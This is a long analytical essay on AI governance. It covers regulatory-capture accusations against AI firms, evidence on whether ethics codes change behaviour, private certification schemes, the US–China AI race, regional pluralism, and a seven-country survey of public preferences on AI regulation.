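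In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged US senators to set up an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke the licences. Reason, a libertarian magazine, called this the start of "cozy crony capitalism". The following month the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay that borrowed the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Yandle had noticed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays were supported both by Baptists, who disapproved of drink, and by bootleggers, who sold it illegally and wanted the shops shut. Andreessen compared AI executives who called for regulation to the bootleggers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has compared AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

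Others in the industry also made the charge. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, warned that licences would concentrate power in a few hands. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture.

The best-known accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He added that SB 53, the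 California AI safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, a 2025 article by Thomas Metcalf that Dickinson cites, gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they don't show what form it would take. A company that knows more than its regulator can persuade the regulator that a safety test is impossible, or that only the company's own expensive test is adequate.

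Yandle's Baptists were sincere. Dismissing all talk of AI risk because OpenAI might gain from it is much the same mistake that Bietti found among critics of ethics washing.

### Testing the charges against each other

The two theories lead to different expectations about what companies will do, as the table sets out.

| | If companies mainly want weaker law | If large companies mainly want barriers |
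|---|---|---|
| A costly binding rule | Firms of all sizes oppose it | Large firms support it, small firms oppose it |
| Exemptions | Large firms seek ones that cover themselves | Large firms resist any that would spare small rivals |
| A voluntary guideline in place of law | Large firms promote it | Large firms gain little, since it keeps nobody out |

Wei and colleagues' evidence on support for binding rules favours the first theory. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two interviewees from European organisations thought that larger companies had more influence over what associations do. If those companies wanted regulation to create barriers, it would be odd for them to work through associations that oppose it. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in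 public. Most of their interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none.

Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One thought that developers were not yet seeking protection because they had not yet turned their products into a business. That reason is now out of date, because the leading developers have very large sales. The other said that legal costs matter little compared with billion-dollar training runs. This argument is stronger, but it applies only to companies that build the most powerful models. A small firm that adapts an open model spends far less, and a licensing requirement could still put it out of business.

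None of the 11 recurring arguments that Birhane and colleagues found in press coverage was a call for stricter rules. But they were looking for arguments that excuse companies from regulation, so they might have missed an executive who demanded licences.

Exemptions are more revealing. SB 53 fits the barrier theory badly, because a company that wanted to shut out start-ups would have little reason to support a law that exempts them from its main duties. The law places some lighter duties on smaller developers of the most powerful models, but few start-ups could afford to train one. Amodei's answer is therefore convincing for small firms but less so for medium-sized ones. In the invented example above, an exemption for companies with sales below €500 million would save the start-up its €20 million, but a firm with sales of €600 million would still pay €20 million. That is over 3% of its sales,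 more than thirty times the share that the largest company pays.

Large companies have also sought exemptions that would help some of their smallest rivals. Yew and Judge report that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for open-source exceptions in SB 1047. These requests are hard to explain with the barrier theory but fit the first theory, at least for Meta, which released its own Llama models as "open source", although others disputed that label. The split between Meta's chief scientist and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also had more to do with how their companies distributed models than with how large the companies were.

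An exemption for a small firm can also serve a special interest. Two of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the start-up Mistral as an adviser and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU AI Act.

Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that a licensing regime would burden, and in 2023 it said it would fund political candidates who opposed regulation it considered misguided. Wei and colleagues question whether such accusations are sincere when they suit the accuser. They cite research on Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulating the ride-for-hire trade. Andreessen may still be right about licences, but his argument deserves the same scrutiny as Altman's.

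Both theories can also be true of the same company, for different rules. The former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because this spares it new expense and makes its competitors do the same. This would explain why Anthropic has been suspected of both. It argued against prescriptive legislation in 2024, though it came to think that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it supported a law that requires large developers to publish safety policies of a kind it had published since 2023. A company that sincerely wanted modest, workable rules would have done the same. A sincere company and a self-interested one would respond differently to a rule that required something they did not yet do, or that cost them more than their rivals.

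## The view that guidelines and industry participation do useful work

Defenders of AI guidelines can concede much of what critics say about motives. A company may sign a set of principles to improve its reputation, or send engineers to a drafting meeting to protect its products, and the public may still get better rules as a result. Their defence makes four claims: principles give lawmakers a vocabulary, developers have knowledge that rule-writers need, drafters can revise a guideline faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and government regulators can be captured too.

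### How a principle became an article of the AI Act

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the result of the plan that Wagner had criticised a year earlier. One of its seven requirements was "human agency and oversight", which the group described several ways to provide. A person might be able to intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it ran, or decide whether, when and how to use it. The guidelines did not specify which of these a particular system needed.

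The EU's AI Act of 2024 cites the guidelines in its preamble, and its Article 14 makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them in use can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. A supplier that ignores its duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

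The principle therefore became law, but legislators had to decide who owed the duty, for which systems, and what the overseer must be able to do. Some of the old vagueness remains. Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing a decision, so lawyers could still argue about whether an official who approves 1,000 decisions a day is overseeing them.

It is harder to show that the AI Act needed the guidelines. European data-protection law had restricted fully automated decisions since 1995, so legislators already had a model for human oversight. The guidelines probably made it easier to assemble the Act's list of duties, which is a smaller achievement than originating them. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the ethicist Mittelstadt (2019) wrote that the principles-based approach could count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties to users,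 meaning duties to put their interests first. The AI Act is binding, but it does not establish such a framework.

### Whether principles change conduct

Where no law applies, AI principles can work only by influencing the people who build and sell AI. Mittelstadt doubts that they will have this influence. The principles closely resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, but he argues that AI development lacks four supports that medicine has.

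Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and owe patients a fiduciary duty, while private developers owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of correcting its own standards. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic towards patients, and respect for patients' wishes grew later, partly in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Hospitals use tested methods for putting principles into daily practice, including ethics committees that consider difficult cases. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, whereas an engineer expelled from a professional association can usually go on working.

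McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested one such code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM, an association of computing professionals, says its code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on questions developers had posted online.

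Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

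The experiment cannot show that the code has little effect on "day-to-day decision-making", though Mittelstadt cites it as evidence of this. It recorded what people said they would do in imaginary situations, where they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. With groups of about 50 professionals, it would probably have missed a shift of 15 percentage points on any one question. The control group had also read that their employer had strong ethical standards, so the comparison measured only what the code added to that message. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, though others found no effect.

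A newer and somewhat larger trial also found no measurable effect. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see a multimedia version of the ACM code or to a control group, then gave both groups ethical dilemmas and questions about their own morals. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues note that participants encountered the code passively, and suggest that more active methods might work better.

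Defenders of principles can argue that medical schools repeat "do no harm", even though it gives students little instruction, because repetition shapes what doctors notice and what they would be ashamed to do. This may make binding rules work better. A doctor who respects patients' choices will use a consent form to explain the treatment, while one who thinks the doctor knows best will just get it signed. On this view, principles and law complement each other, and having people read a code once is a weak test of its effect.

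The evidence for this reply is suggestive but thin. Mittelstadt reports a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, and it found that a code reduced unethical behaviour only when an organisation made it part of its culture and enforced it. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) tried out a procedure from business ethics on developers. The developers showed more responsibility even though they had no motivation of their own to use it, which suggests that structured procedures work better than simply reading a text. But *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025) reports a classroom experiment in which 124 participants had to follow a policy on explaining AI models. The policy's length affected how they dealt with some of its requirements, its purpose had no effect, and most of the explanations were poor.

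Outside computing, *Quality matters* (2025), by the IBE, a British institute that promotes business ethics, found that only high-quality codes were associated with more favourable employee views on matters such as pay and leadership. Well-run companies may simply have both better codes and more satisfied employees, and employees' opinions of the leadership are weak evidence of how a company treats anyone else.

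Programmers at least use some of the same vocabulary as AI ethics guidelines. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) examined 40,079 files of instructions for AI coding agents, which write and change software. Of these files, 39.4% contained statements related to ethical principles, mainly accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. But the statements mostly concerned the software's developers and maintainers, whereas public guidelines aim to protect users and society. Programmers have their own reasons to want reliable code, so the shared words need not come from any guideline. Gao also did not test whether the agents followed the instructions.

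*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. *In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) replies that this criticism is mostly unfair and that various guidelines already include what Munn proposes instead. Even if Lundgren is right about what guidelines contain, the experiments give little reason to expect anyone to act on a guideline merely because it exists. The defence of principles is much stronger when they lead to a law, or when an employer builds them into a procedure that staff must follow.

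### What developers know

Rules written without companies' involvement may not work. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, want public bodies to make AI policy but accept that technical expertise in AI lies largely in private firms. Mulligan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, whose approach the article defends.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball explains that several laws and proposals cover only AI models above a certain threshold, usually of computing power used in training. Developers then introduced "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main stage. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, even though they were among the most capable in existence. A duty to monitor how customers use a model can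 also fail, since developers of open models often cannot carry it out.

These are good reasons to consult developers, but not to let them choose the rule. Ball was working at research organisations when he proposed his remedy for the threshold problem, which is to regulate the companies at the frontier instead of individual models. Governments can also hire experts. Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to study advanced models, have by most accounts recruited able staff despite the difficulties of public-sector hiring.

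Developers also lack some of the necessary knowledge. Mulligan and Bamberger observe that the organisations that use AI, their workers and the people it affects all hold information about what it does. A developer may know how often its diagnostic system is wrong in tests, but nurses will know whether anyone on a busy ward has time to question the results. A drafting group would therefore lack expertise if it included only developers, just as it would if it excluded them.

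### How quickly a guideline can change

The OECD revised its AI principles twice in their first five years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU did not adopt it until 2024. Because AI changes so fast, guidelines that a committee can correct in a few months have an advantage over legislation.

Yet soft law can also go unrevised for long periods. The ACM left its code unchanged from 1992 to 2018, even as web search, social media and smartphones arrived. Without legal force, there may be little pressure to update a guideline. The same flexibility also lets an issuer weaken a guideline quickly, especially if it is a single company that needs nobody else's agreement.

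Lawmakers can gain some speed by putting the duty in a statute and the technical details in a code of practice. Binding law can also develop without new legislation, since courts adapt it as new kinds of harm come before them. Ball values this for most uses of AI, but he does not want judges and juries to set the standards for frontier AI companies. Judges and juries have no particular expertise, similar cases can end in very different awards, and he thinks one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

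### Private certifiers in place of a central regulator

The usual alternative to the courts is an agency. Ball expects that a new AI agency would be easy to capture, and so do Mulligan and Bamberger. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that a few very rich companies with similar interests would have its undivided attention, whereas an agency that oversees many industries hears from rival interests. They would therefore build AI expertise inside existing agencies, which already know fields such as medicine or finance and have authority to protect people's rights there. They say that industry leaders who supported a new agency in 2023 have since changed their minds. By May 2025 Sam Altman was asking senators for a single "light touch" federal framework.

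Ball worries that a central regulator would give industries threatened by AI, such as law, health care and education, one place to lobby for rules that protect their jobs. They might seek, for example, a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work. He worries less that AI companies would use the agency to keep out competitors, which he says technology firms have seldom tried to do in recent decades.

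His alternative divides the work between government and private bodies. A legislature would create a commission to license several private certifiers, after checking their technical and legal competence and their independence from industry. An AI developer could choose whether to join and which certifier to use. The certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year. The proposal draws heavily on a paper about "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Ball discloses that Clark's company, Anthropic, would be among those covered.

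In return for joining, a developer would gain protection from tort claims, the lawsuits in which injured people seek compensation, when somebody else's misuse of its model caused the harm. If a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, the victims could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, or claims under other laws such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

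Ball compares developers with telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of fraud committed by phone. But he also notes that many industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison supports his bargain only if the certifiers are strict, because otherwise the public gives up its right to sue and gets little safety in exchange.

Competition between certifiers could easily produce that outcome, because developers might choose the most lenient one. Ball's main safeguard is a collective penalty. If a certifier negligently overlooks one client's failings, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and then all its clients lose their protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year and that the protection is worth $500 million. The developer should choose a stricter certifier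 if that would cut the annual risk of losing the protection by more than two percentage points.

The threat to revoke a certifier's licence would be less convincing if every large developer used that certifier, because revocation would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once and a commission might well be reluctant to do that. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. He also recognises that certifiers will need staff from the AI industry, some of whom may have a financial interest in the companies they audit. He suggests making those staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who recently worked in the industry.

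Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to study a similar market, though in their version every AI company must use a private regulator. Each regulator chooses whether to pay for good detection methods. Companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. In the model, careful regulators lose money and careless ones break even, so regulators will be careless unless the government changes their incentives. A flat payment to every regulator does not help, because the careless ones receive it too.

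Paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch undermines itself, because companies behave safely once they see that a regulator is good at detection. That leaves nobody to catch and no reward to cover the regulator's costs. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have detected. Ball's threat to revoke licences works in much the same way, since a certifier stays in business unless the commission discovers its negligence.

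In the model, when the risks are uncertain, such a market balances safety against excessive regulation better than direct government regulation does. But the government must be able to discover what the private regulators missed. Ball prefers private bodies partly because he expects government to be short of money and slow to adopt new technology. A commission with those weaknesses might never learn that a certifier had been lenient.

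## Three views of AI ethics in the rivalry between states

A private certifier, like any regulator, works well only if the government overseeing it wants to find its mistakes. A government that sees AI as a contest with a rival state may not want to find them, because strict rules could slow down the companies it relies on. Some critics conclude that rivalry between states corrupts AI ethics. Many officials in Washington and Beijing think that a country must stay ahead in AI, or at least catch up, before its principles can have much influence. Others want neither the United States nor China to set the standard and believe that countries may reasonably write different rules.

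### Rivalry as a threat to ethics

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticizes the race argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. According to this argument, the country that first builds the most capable AI will gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. Because safety rules slow development, the argument goes, each month of delay reduces the country's security more than the rules improve it, so the country should win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and points out that it makes sense only if a lead will last, rules slow development enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer even without safeguards.

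An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to require safety tests. A state that drops the tests while its rival keeps them gains a lead, and the rival loses the same amount. Each state that drops them also adds to the risk of accidents and leaks, which lowers each state's score by 3 points.

| Result for one state | If a lead is worth 4 | If a lead is worth 2 |
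|---|---|---|
| Both keep the tests | 0 | 0 |
| It drops them, its rival keeps them | +1 | −1 |
| It keeps them, its rival drops them | −7 | −5 |
| Both drop them | −6 | −6 |

When a lead is worth 4 points, each state does better by dropping the tests, whatever the other does, so both end up at −6. They could avoid this only through an agreement that each trusted the other to keep. When a lead is worth 2 points, each state does better by keeping the tests, whatever the other does, so they don't need a treaty.

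Abiri uses both pictures. The paper's title fits a lead worth 4, as does its comparison with the "security dilemma", in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm the other until both are less safe. But Abiri also claims that dropping rules fails to achieve the racers' own goals, which is true only with the smaller lead. The difference matters because a country that unilaterally refuses to race is acting wisely only if the lead is small.

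Abiri has fairly good evidence that leads are short. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7%, even though private investors had put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Costs had fallen, developers had released many models openly, and researchers had taken their know-how to new jobs. But these figures are now old, and votes on chatbot answers may be weak evidence about military uses. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if it came at the right moment. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, but doubts that it would.

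The evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. Abiri notes that the American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but ten months is still a very long time in AI. Abiri also denies that Chinese companies race ahead without rules, citing Baidu, whose chatbot had to wait about six months for a compulsory security assessment. Other Chinese models later got through in weeks. But if a lead lasts only months, a wait like Baidu's could use up all of it, so the example supports the view that rules cause serious delay.

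Abiri's most persuasive argument is that arriving first may not make a country safer. If AI spreads quickly, rivals and criminals will soon have whatever the leader built. Meta's LLaMA model, for instance, leaked in March 2023, and other developers soon built on it. A country that skips the tests on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may therefore be arming its enemies, and the danger would last much longer than its lead of a few months. Abiri worries most about future systems that nobody could control, because a country might not get a second chance to add the safeguards it left out.

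### How companies and governments reinforce each other

AI companies have obvious reasons to repeat the story that countries are in an AI race. When the White House asked for comments on AI policy in early 2025, OpenAI warned that US state laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google, also citing security, wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful models.

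*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on a school of political economy which holds that states often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by constraining them. For example, the United States could monitor much of the world's internet traffic because American companies carried it, which gave the government a reason to leave those companies in private hands and regulate them lightly. A government that hopes to gain similar power from AI will hesitate to restrain the companies that might provide it. Reis doubts that regulation alone can overcome these incentives and looks to AI engineers to pressure their employers, as Google staff did in 2018 over a Pentagon contract.

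Companies and the state can become so close that they act as one, and people can then reasonably disagree about whether the state is in charge or the companies have captured it. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, observes that a few powerful companies are easier for a state to monitor than many small ones, but also better able to capture it.

This makes capture hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires that the companies' own actions helped to change policy. If officials would have dropped the rules anyway because they feared China, the companies merely benefited. Abiri concedes that commercial interest cannot explain why policymakers who sincerely want security believe the race story, and suggests that people tend to see contests as more win-or-lose than they are. Evidence about the order of events would help. Mark Zuckerberg's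 notes for a 2018 Senate hearing contained the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes show that a company had the argument ready early, but not that it persuaded anybody.

### Winning first

People who put winning first can still care about ethics. They argue that a country's principles spread as it gains power. A country that buys another's AI systems also adopts the standards built into them, and other governments listen to the leader when they negotiate rules. If a limit on AI causes a democracy to lose its lead, a government with worse values gains that influence, and the world may end up with less of whatever the limit protected.

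Abiri collected statements in which American politicians of both parties reason this way. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, warned in 2023 that China's ruling party might overtake the United States and write the world's rules for AI. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI, but he also called for safeguards.

The Trump administration and its allies went further. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned European governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, which he said used AI for surveillance and propaganda. In July 2025 the administration published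 an AI Action Plan that, according to CERRE, had three aims: faster innovation, more infrastructure at home, and worldwide adoption of American AI, from chips to software and standards. The third aim shows most clearly how a country that leads in technology could come to lead in setting norms.

The argument for winning the race first and restoring limits later has two weaknesses. First, it gives no date for the end of the race, and if a rival is always close behind, the time to restore the limits may never come. Second, a country that drops its limits to stay ahead will also export AI built without them, so winning would spread its products without the values that justified the race. The argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that causes long delays and protects few people than against a useful rule that imposes little burden. Its supporters seldom make that distinction when they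 talk about regulation in general.

The Chinese government makes a similar argument but puts more weight on development and sovereignty. In 2023 Zhang Jun, its ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" wanted "technological hegemony" and was obstructing other countries' progress. A few months later, Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui told an international summit that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. By this reasoning, limits designed by rich countries would preserve those countries' advantage. China's 2025 policy describes AI as an international public good and calls for cooperation under the UN.

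A country that is behind in AI would naturally call for equality between states. But China has also planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it pledges in its new five-year plan to "win the battle" for core technologies. An equal right for states also does not in itself benefit their people. CERRE finds little concern for fundamental rights in Chinese AI policy, and Beijing's rules require chatbots to respect "core socialist values". Abiri acknowledges that outsiders must infer the government's motives mostly from its public statements, because its internal debates are secret.

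### Different rules for different countries

Most countries will not win the AI race whatever they do. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 documents published between 2015 and 2024 by APEC, a Pacific trade forum; ASEAN, a group of South-East Asian states; the African Union; and the G20. The stated aim of their project, at Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, is to challenge the idea of an AI arms race.

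The four groups shared ten priorities, including education, work and climate, but pursued them by different means. To reduce bias, APEC favoured supervised experiments with new rules, and ASEAN asked those who deploy AI to build in safeguards. The African Union promised to narrow the underlying social gaps, while the G20 wanted more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues call such approaches functionally equivalent, meaning that they look different but can achieve similar results. A European negotiator should therefore ask whether ASEAN's audits protect people as well as a European law would, rather than whether ASEAN has copied the law.

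Some of the differences are justified. Very small businesses, many of them informal, employ about 117 million people in the ASEAN countries, more than formal companies do. A rule that makes employers explain an algorithm's decisions would not help a street vendor whose payment app refuses her credit, because she needs a rule that applies to the app.

However, the documents do not show that the different approaches work equally well. Turobov and colleagues examined what the groups wrote, not the effects, and shared priorities as broad as "digital transformation" are no more evidence of agreement than the headings that Jobin and colleagues counted. On data, the African Union wants each state to control what passes through its networks, while APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely. Turobov and colleagues call these opposing policies functionally equivalent because each suits the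 members that chose it. By that standard, almost any policy would be equivalent to its opposite. The groups also do not form a camp separate from the United States and China, which both belong to APEC and the G20.

Pluralism could also become an excuse for weak rules. Turobov and colleagues reply that the groups compete to train workers and attract good investment, not to deregulate. Their evidence, however, is mostly the groups' own promises. G20 ministers have accepted "self-regulatory measures" as one legitimate approach. A company could use the same reasoning to claim that its private code is equivalent to a law, but nobody should believe this until someone has checked the results.

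*Pragmatic pluralism* is mainly about what works, but other writers object to uniform rules because they are unjust. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that AI systems and laws from the United States, Europe and China can impose those powers' values on poorer countries. They cautiously compare this to colonial rulers imposing their customs. For example, a chatbot with a female persona might bring foreign expectations of women into an African community. This harm can occur unintentionally when foreign systems become so common that local alternatives cost too much to develop. Outsiders may then also stop treating local people's ways of describing a harm as knowledge, which philosophers call hermeneutical injustice.

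Yet Gwagwa and Mollema fear that fragmented rules would make capture easier for authoritarian states and unscrupulous companies, and would leave small countries to bargain alone. So they want a global agreement on the main benefits and harms of AI and on essential standards, with poorer countries taking a full part in writing it. Such participation is hard to arrange. According to an ASEAN speech that Turobov and colleagues quote, 118 UN members, mostly in the global South, were missing from major initiatives on AI governance.

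Some middle-sized states have more influence. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that nobody can fully inspect how an advanced AI system works, so governments have to rely on certificates, audits and other procedures. A technically capable country that both sides trust can supply these procedures or translate between rival sets of rules. Singapore does this by cooperating with different powers on different subjects and by fitting OECD principles, technical standards and ASEAN rules into one framework. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift the discussion from security and precaution towards development and inclusion. South Korea mostly delays its choices, because it is an American ally that sent more than half its chip exports to China in 2024.

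Tran does not claim that these countries planned their roles, or that a position between the powers automatically brings influence. The South Korean example is more about the chip trade than ethics, and it shows that a broker's freedom can be fragile. Two Korean companies could keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories only because the US government permitted it, and in 2025 the Trump administration hinted that it might withdraw that permission.

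Respect for national differences also leaves open whose values a government is defending. A government may say its rules reflect the national culture when many of its citizens want something else, and only evidence of what citizens want can show whether that claim is true.

### The European Union as an exporter of values

The EU has no serious prospect of leading the AI race soon, but it has written the best-known AI law. In *Digital Sovereignty and the EU's Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values*, Coletti, Ducci and Moro see the EU as a "normative power", which influences others by shaping their idea of what is normal rather than by force or money. They studied 20 official documents on AI published since 2018. In one, the European Commission said the EU was less concerned with winning a race than with developing AI true to its values. The legal scholar Anu Bradford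 likewise argues that fundamental rights drive the EU's digital laws, which it then exports.

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, disagree. They argue that the EU's laws mainly manage risks and keep the peace among member states with different interests and a long history of conflict. They see the language of rights as "rhetorical cover". They say that the EU must show that its rules work instead of relying on the moral authority of rights, but they do not say that the American approach is better.

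CERRE mentions a fact that seems to support them: the EU passed its AI Act under its power to harmonise rules for the common market. But the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, so an act's legal basis is poor evidence of the motive for it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A law can balance interests and still protect rights, and the EU can export a compromise as easily as a principle. The important disagreement is over how far other countries should follow the EU's example. If the AI Act is partly a local bargain, another democracy may strike a different one and care just as much about rights. A country that copies the Act would also copy whatever exemptions European companies and ministries had obtained, even if nobody there had asked for them.

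It is also unclear how far the EU's approach has spread to other countries. Coletti and colleagues studied how the EU describes itself, so their work cannot show whether others followed it. Turobov and colleagues note that after seven years of its data-protection law, the EU had issued just 16 decisions accepting other countries' protections as adequate. That figure probably understates the EU's influence, since a country can imitate European law without obtaining such a decision.

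CERRE recommends that the EU join middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan in offering an alternative to the American and Chinese models. It wants moderate state control and stronger competition between AI companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project. Moderate control would suit both companies, but CERRE also recommends tougher enforcement of competition law, which might not suit them.

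### What each view predicts

If rivalry corrupts ethics, states will agree on attractive principles and then exempt the activities that matter most to the rivalry, above all defence and intelligence. They will also weaken strict drafts when a rival seems to be gaining. The need for secrecy can justify some exemptions, so better evidence of corruption would be exemptions that go well beyond their stated reason, such as a defence exemption that also covers a company's civilian products.

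If the people who put winning first are right, countries that depend on American or Chinese AI should bring their rules closer to their supplier's norms. The leading state should also tighten its own rules as its lead becomes more secure. If it has a comfortable lead and still rejects every limit as too burdensome, that would suggest its government or its companies never wanted the limits.

Pluralists should expect distinct rules that work about equally well. A person wrongly refused a loan in Jakarta might complain to a banking regulator, while one in Nairobi might go to a data-protection office, but both should be able to get the decision corrected. If neither can, the difference between their countries' rules doesn't justify either set. A vague joint declaration that everybody signs would fit all three views, so the evidence to choose between them has to come from the exemptions, the later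 revisions and what happens when somebody complains.

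## What different groups want and whether guidelines reflect it

Researchers can check whether a government's AI rules reflect its citizens' values by asking the citizens. They can also compare the public's answers with those of the people who build AI, the organisations that lobby over it and the people who write guidelines. These groups agree on a good deal, but not on what should come first, so it matters who writes the guidelines.

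### A choice experiment in seven countries

The best evidence on what the public wants comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026). In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Nearly everybody will say yes if a survey simply asks whether AI should be safe, which is little help to a drafter who has to choose between safety and something else. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one. Each proposal had a randomly chosen purpose (strengthening people's safety or strengthening innovation), author (government or technology firms) and level (national or international). For example, one proposal might have governments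 write international rules to promote innovation, while the other had firms write national rules to protect safety. Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war.

Because the proposals' features were assigned at random, safety and innovation proposals were otherwise alike on average, so any difference in how often people chose them came from their purpose. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. This gap slightly understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. They preferred government over firms and international over national rules much more weakly, by about 3 points each.

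Countries differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives each preference in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
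| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, and they wanted governments to write the rules, preferring national rules to international ones. But they had no clear preference for safety over innovation, and Indian respondents' preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves, and Americans had no preference between national and international rules.

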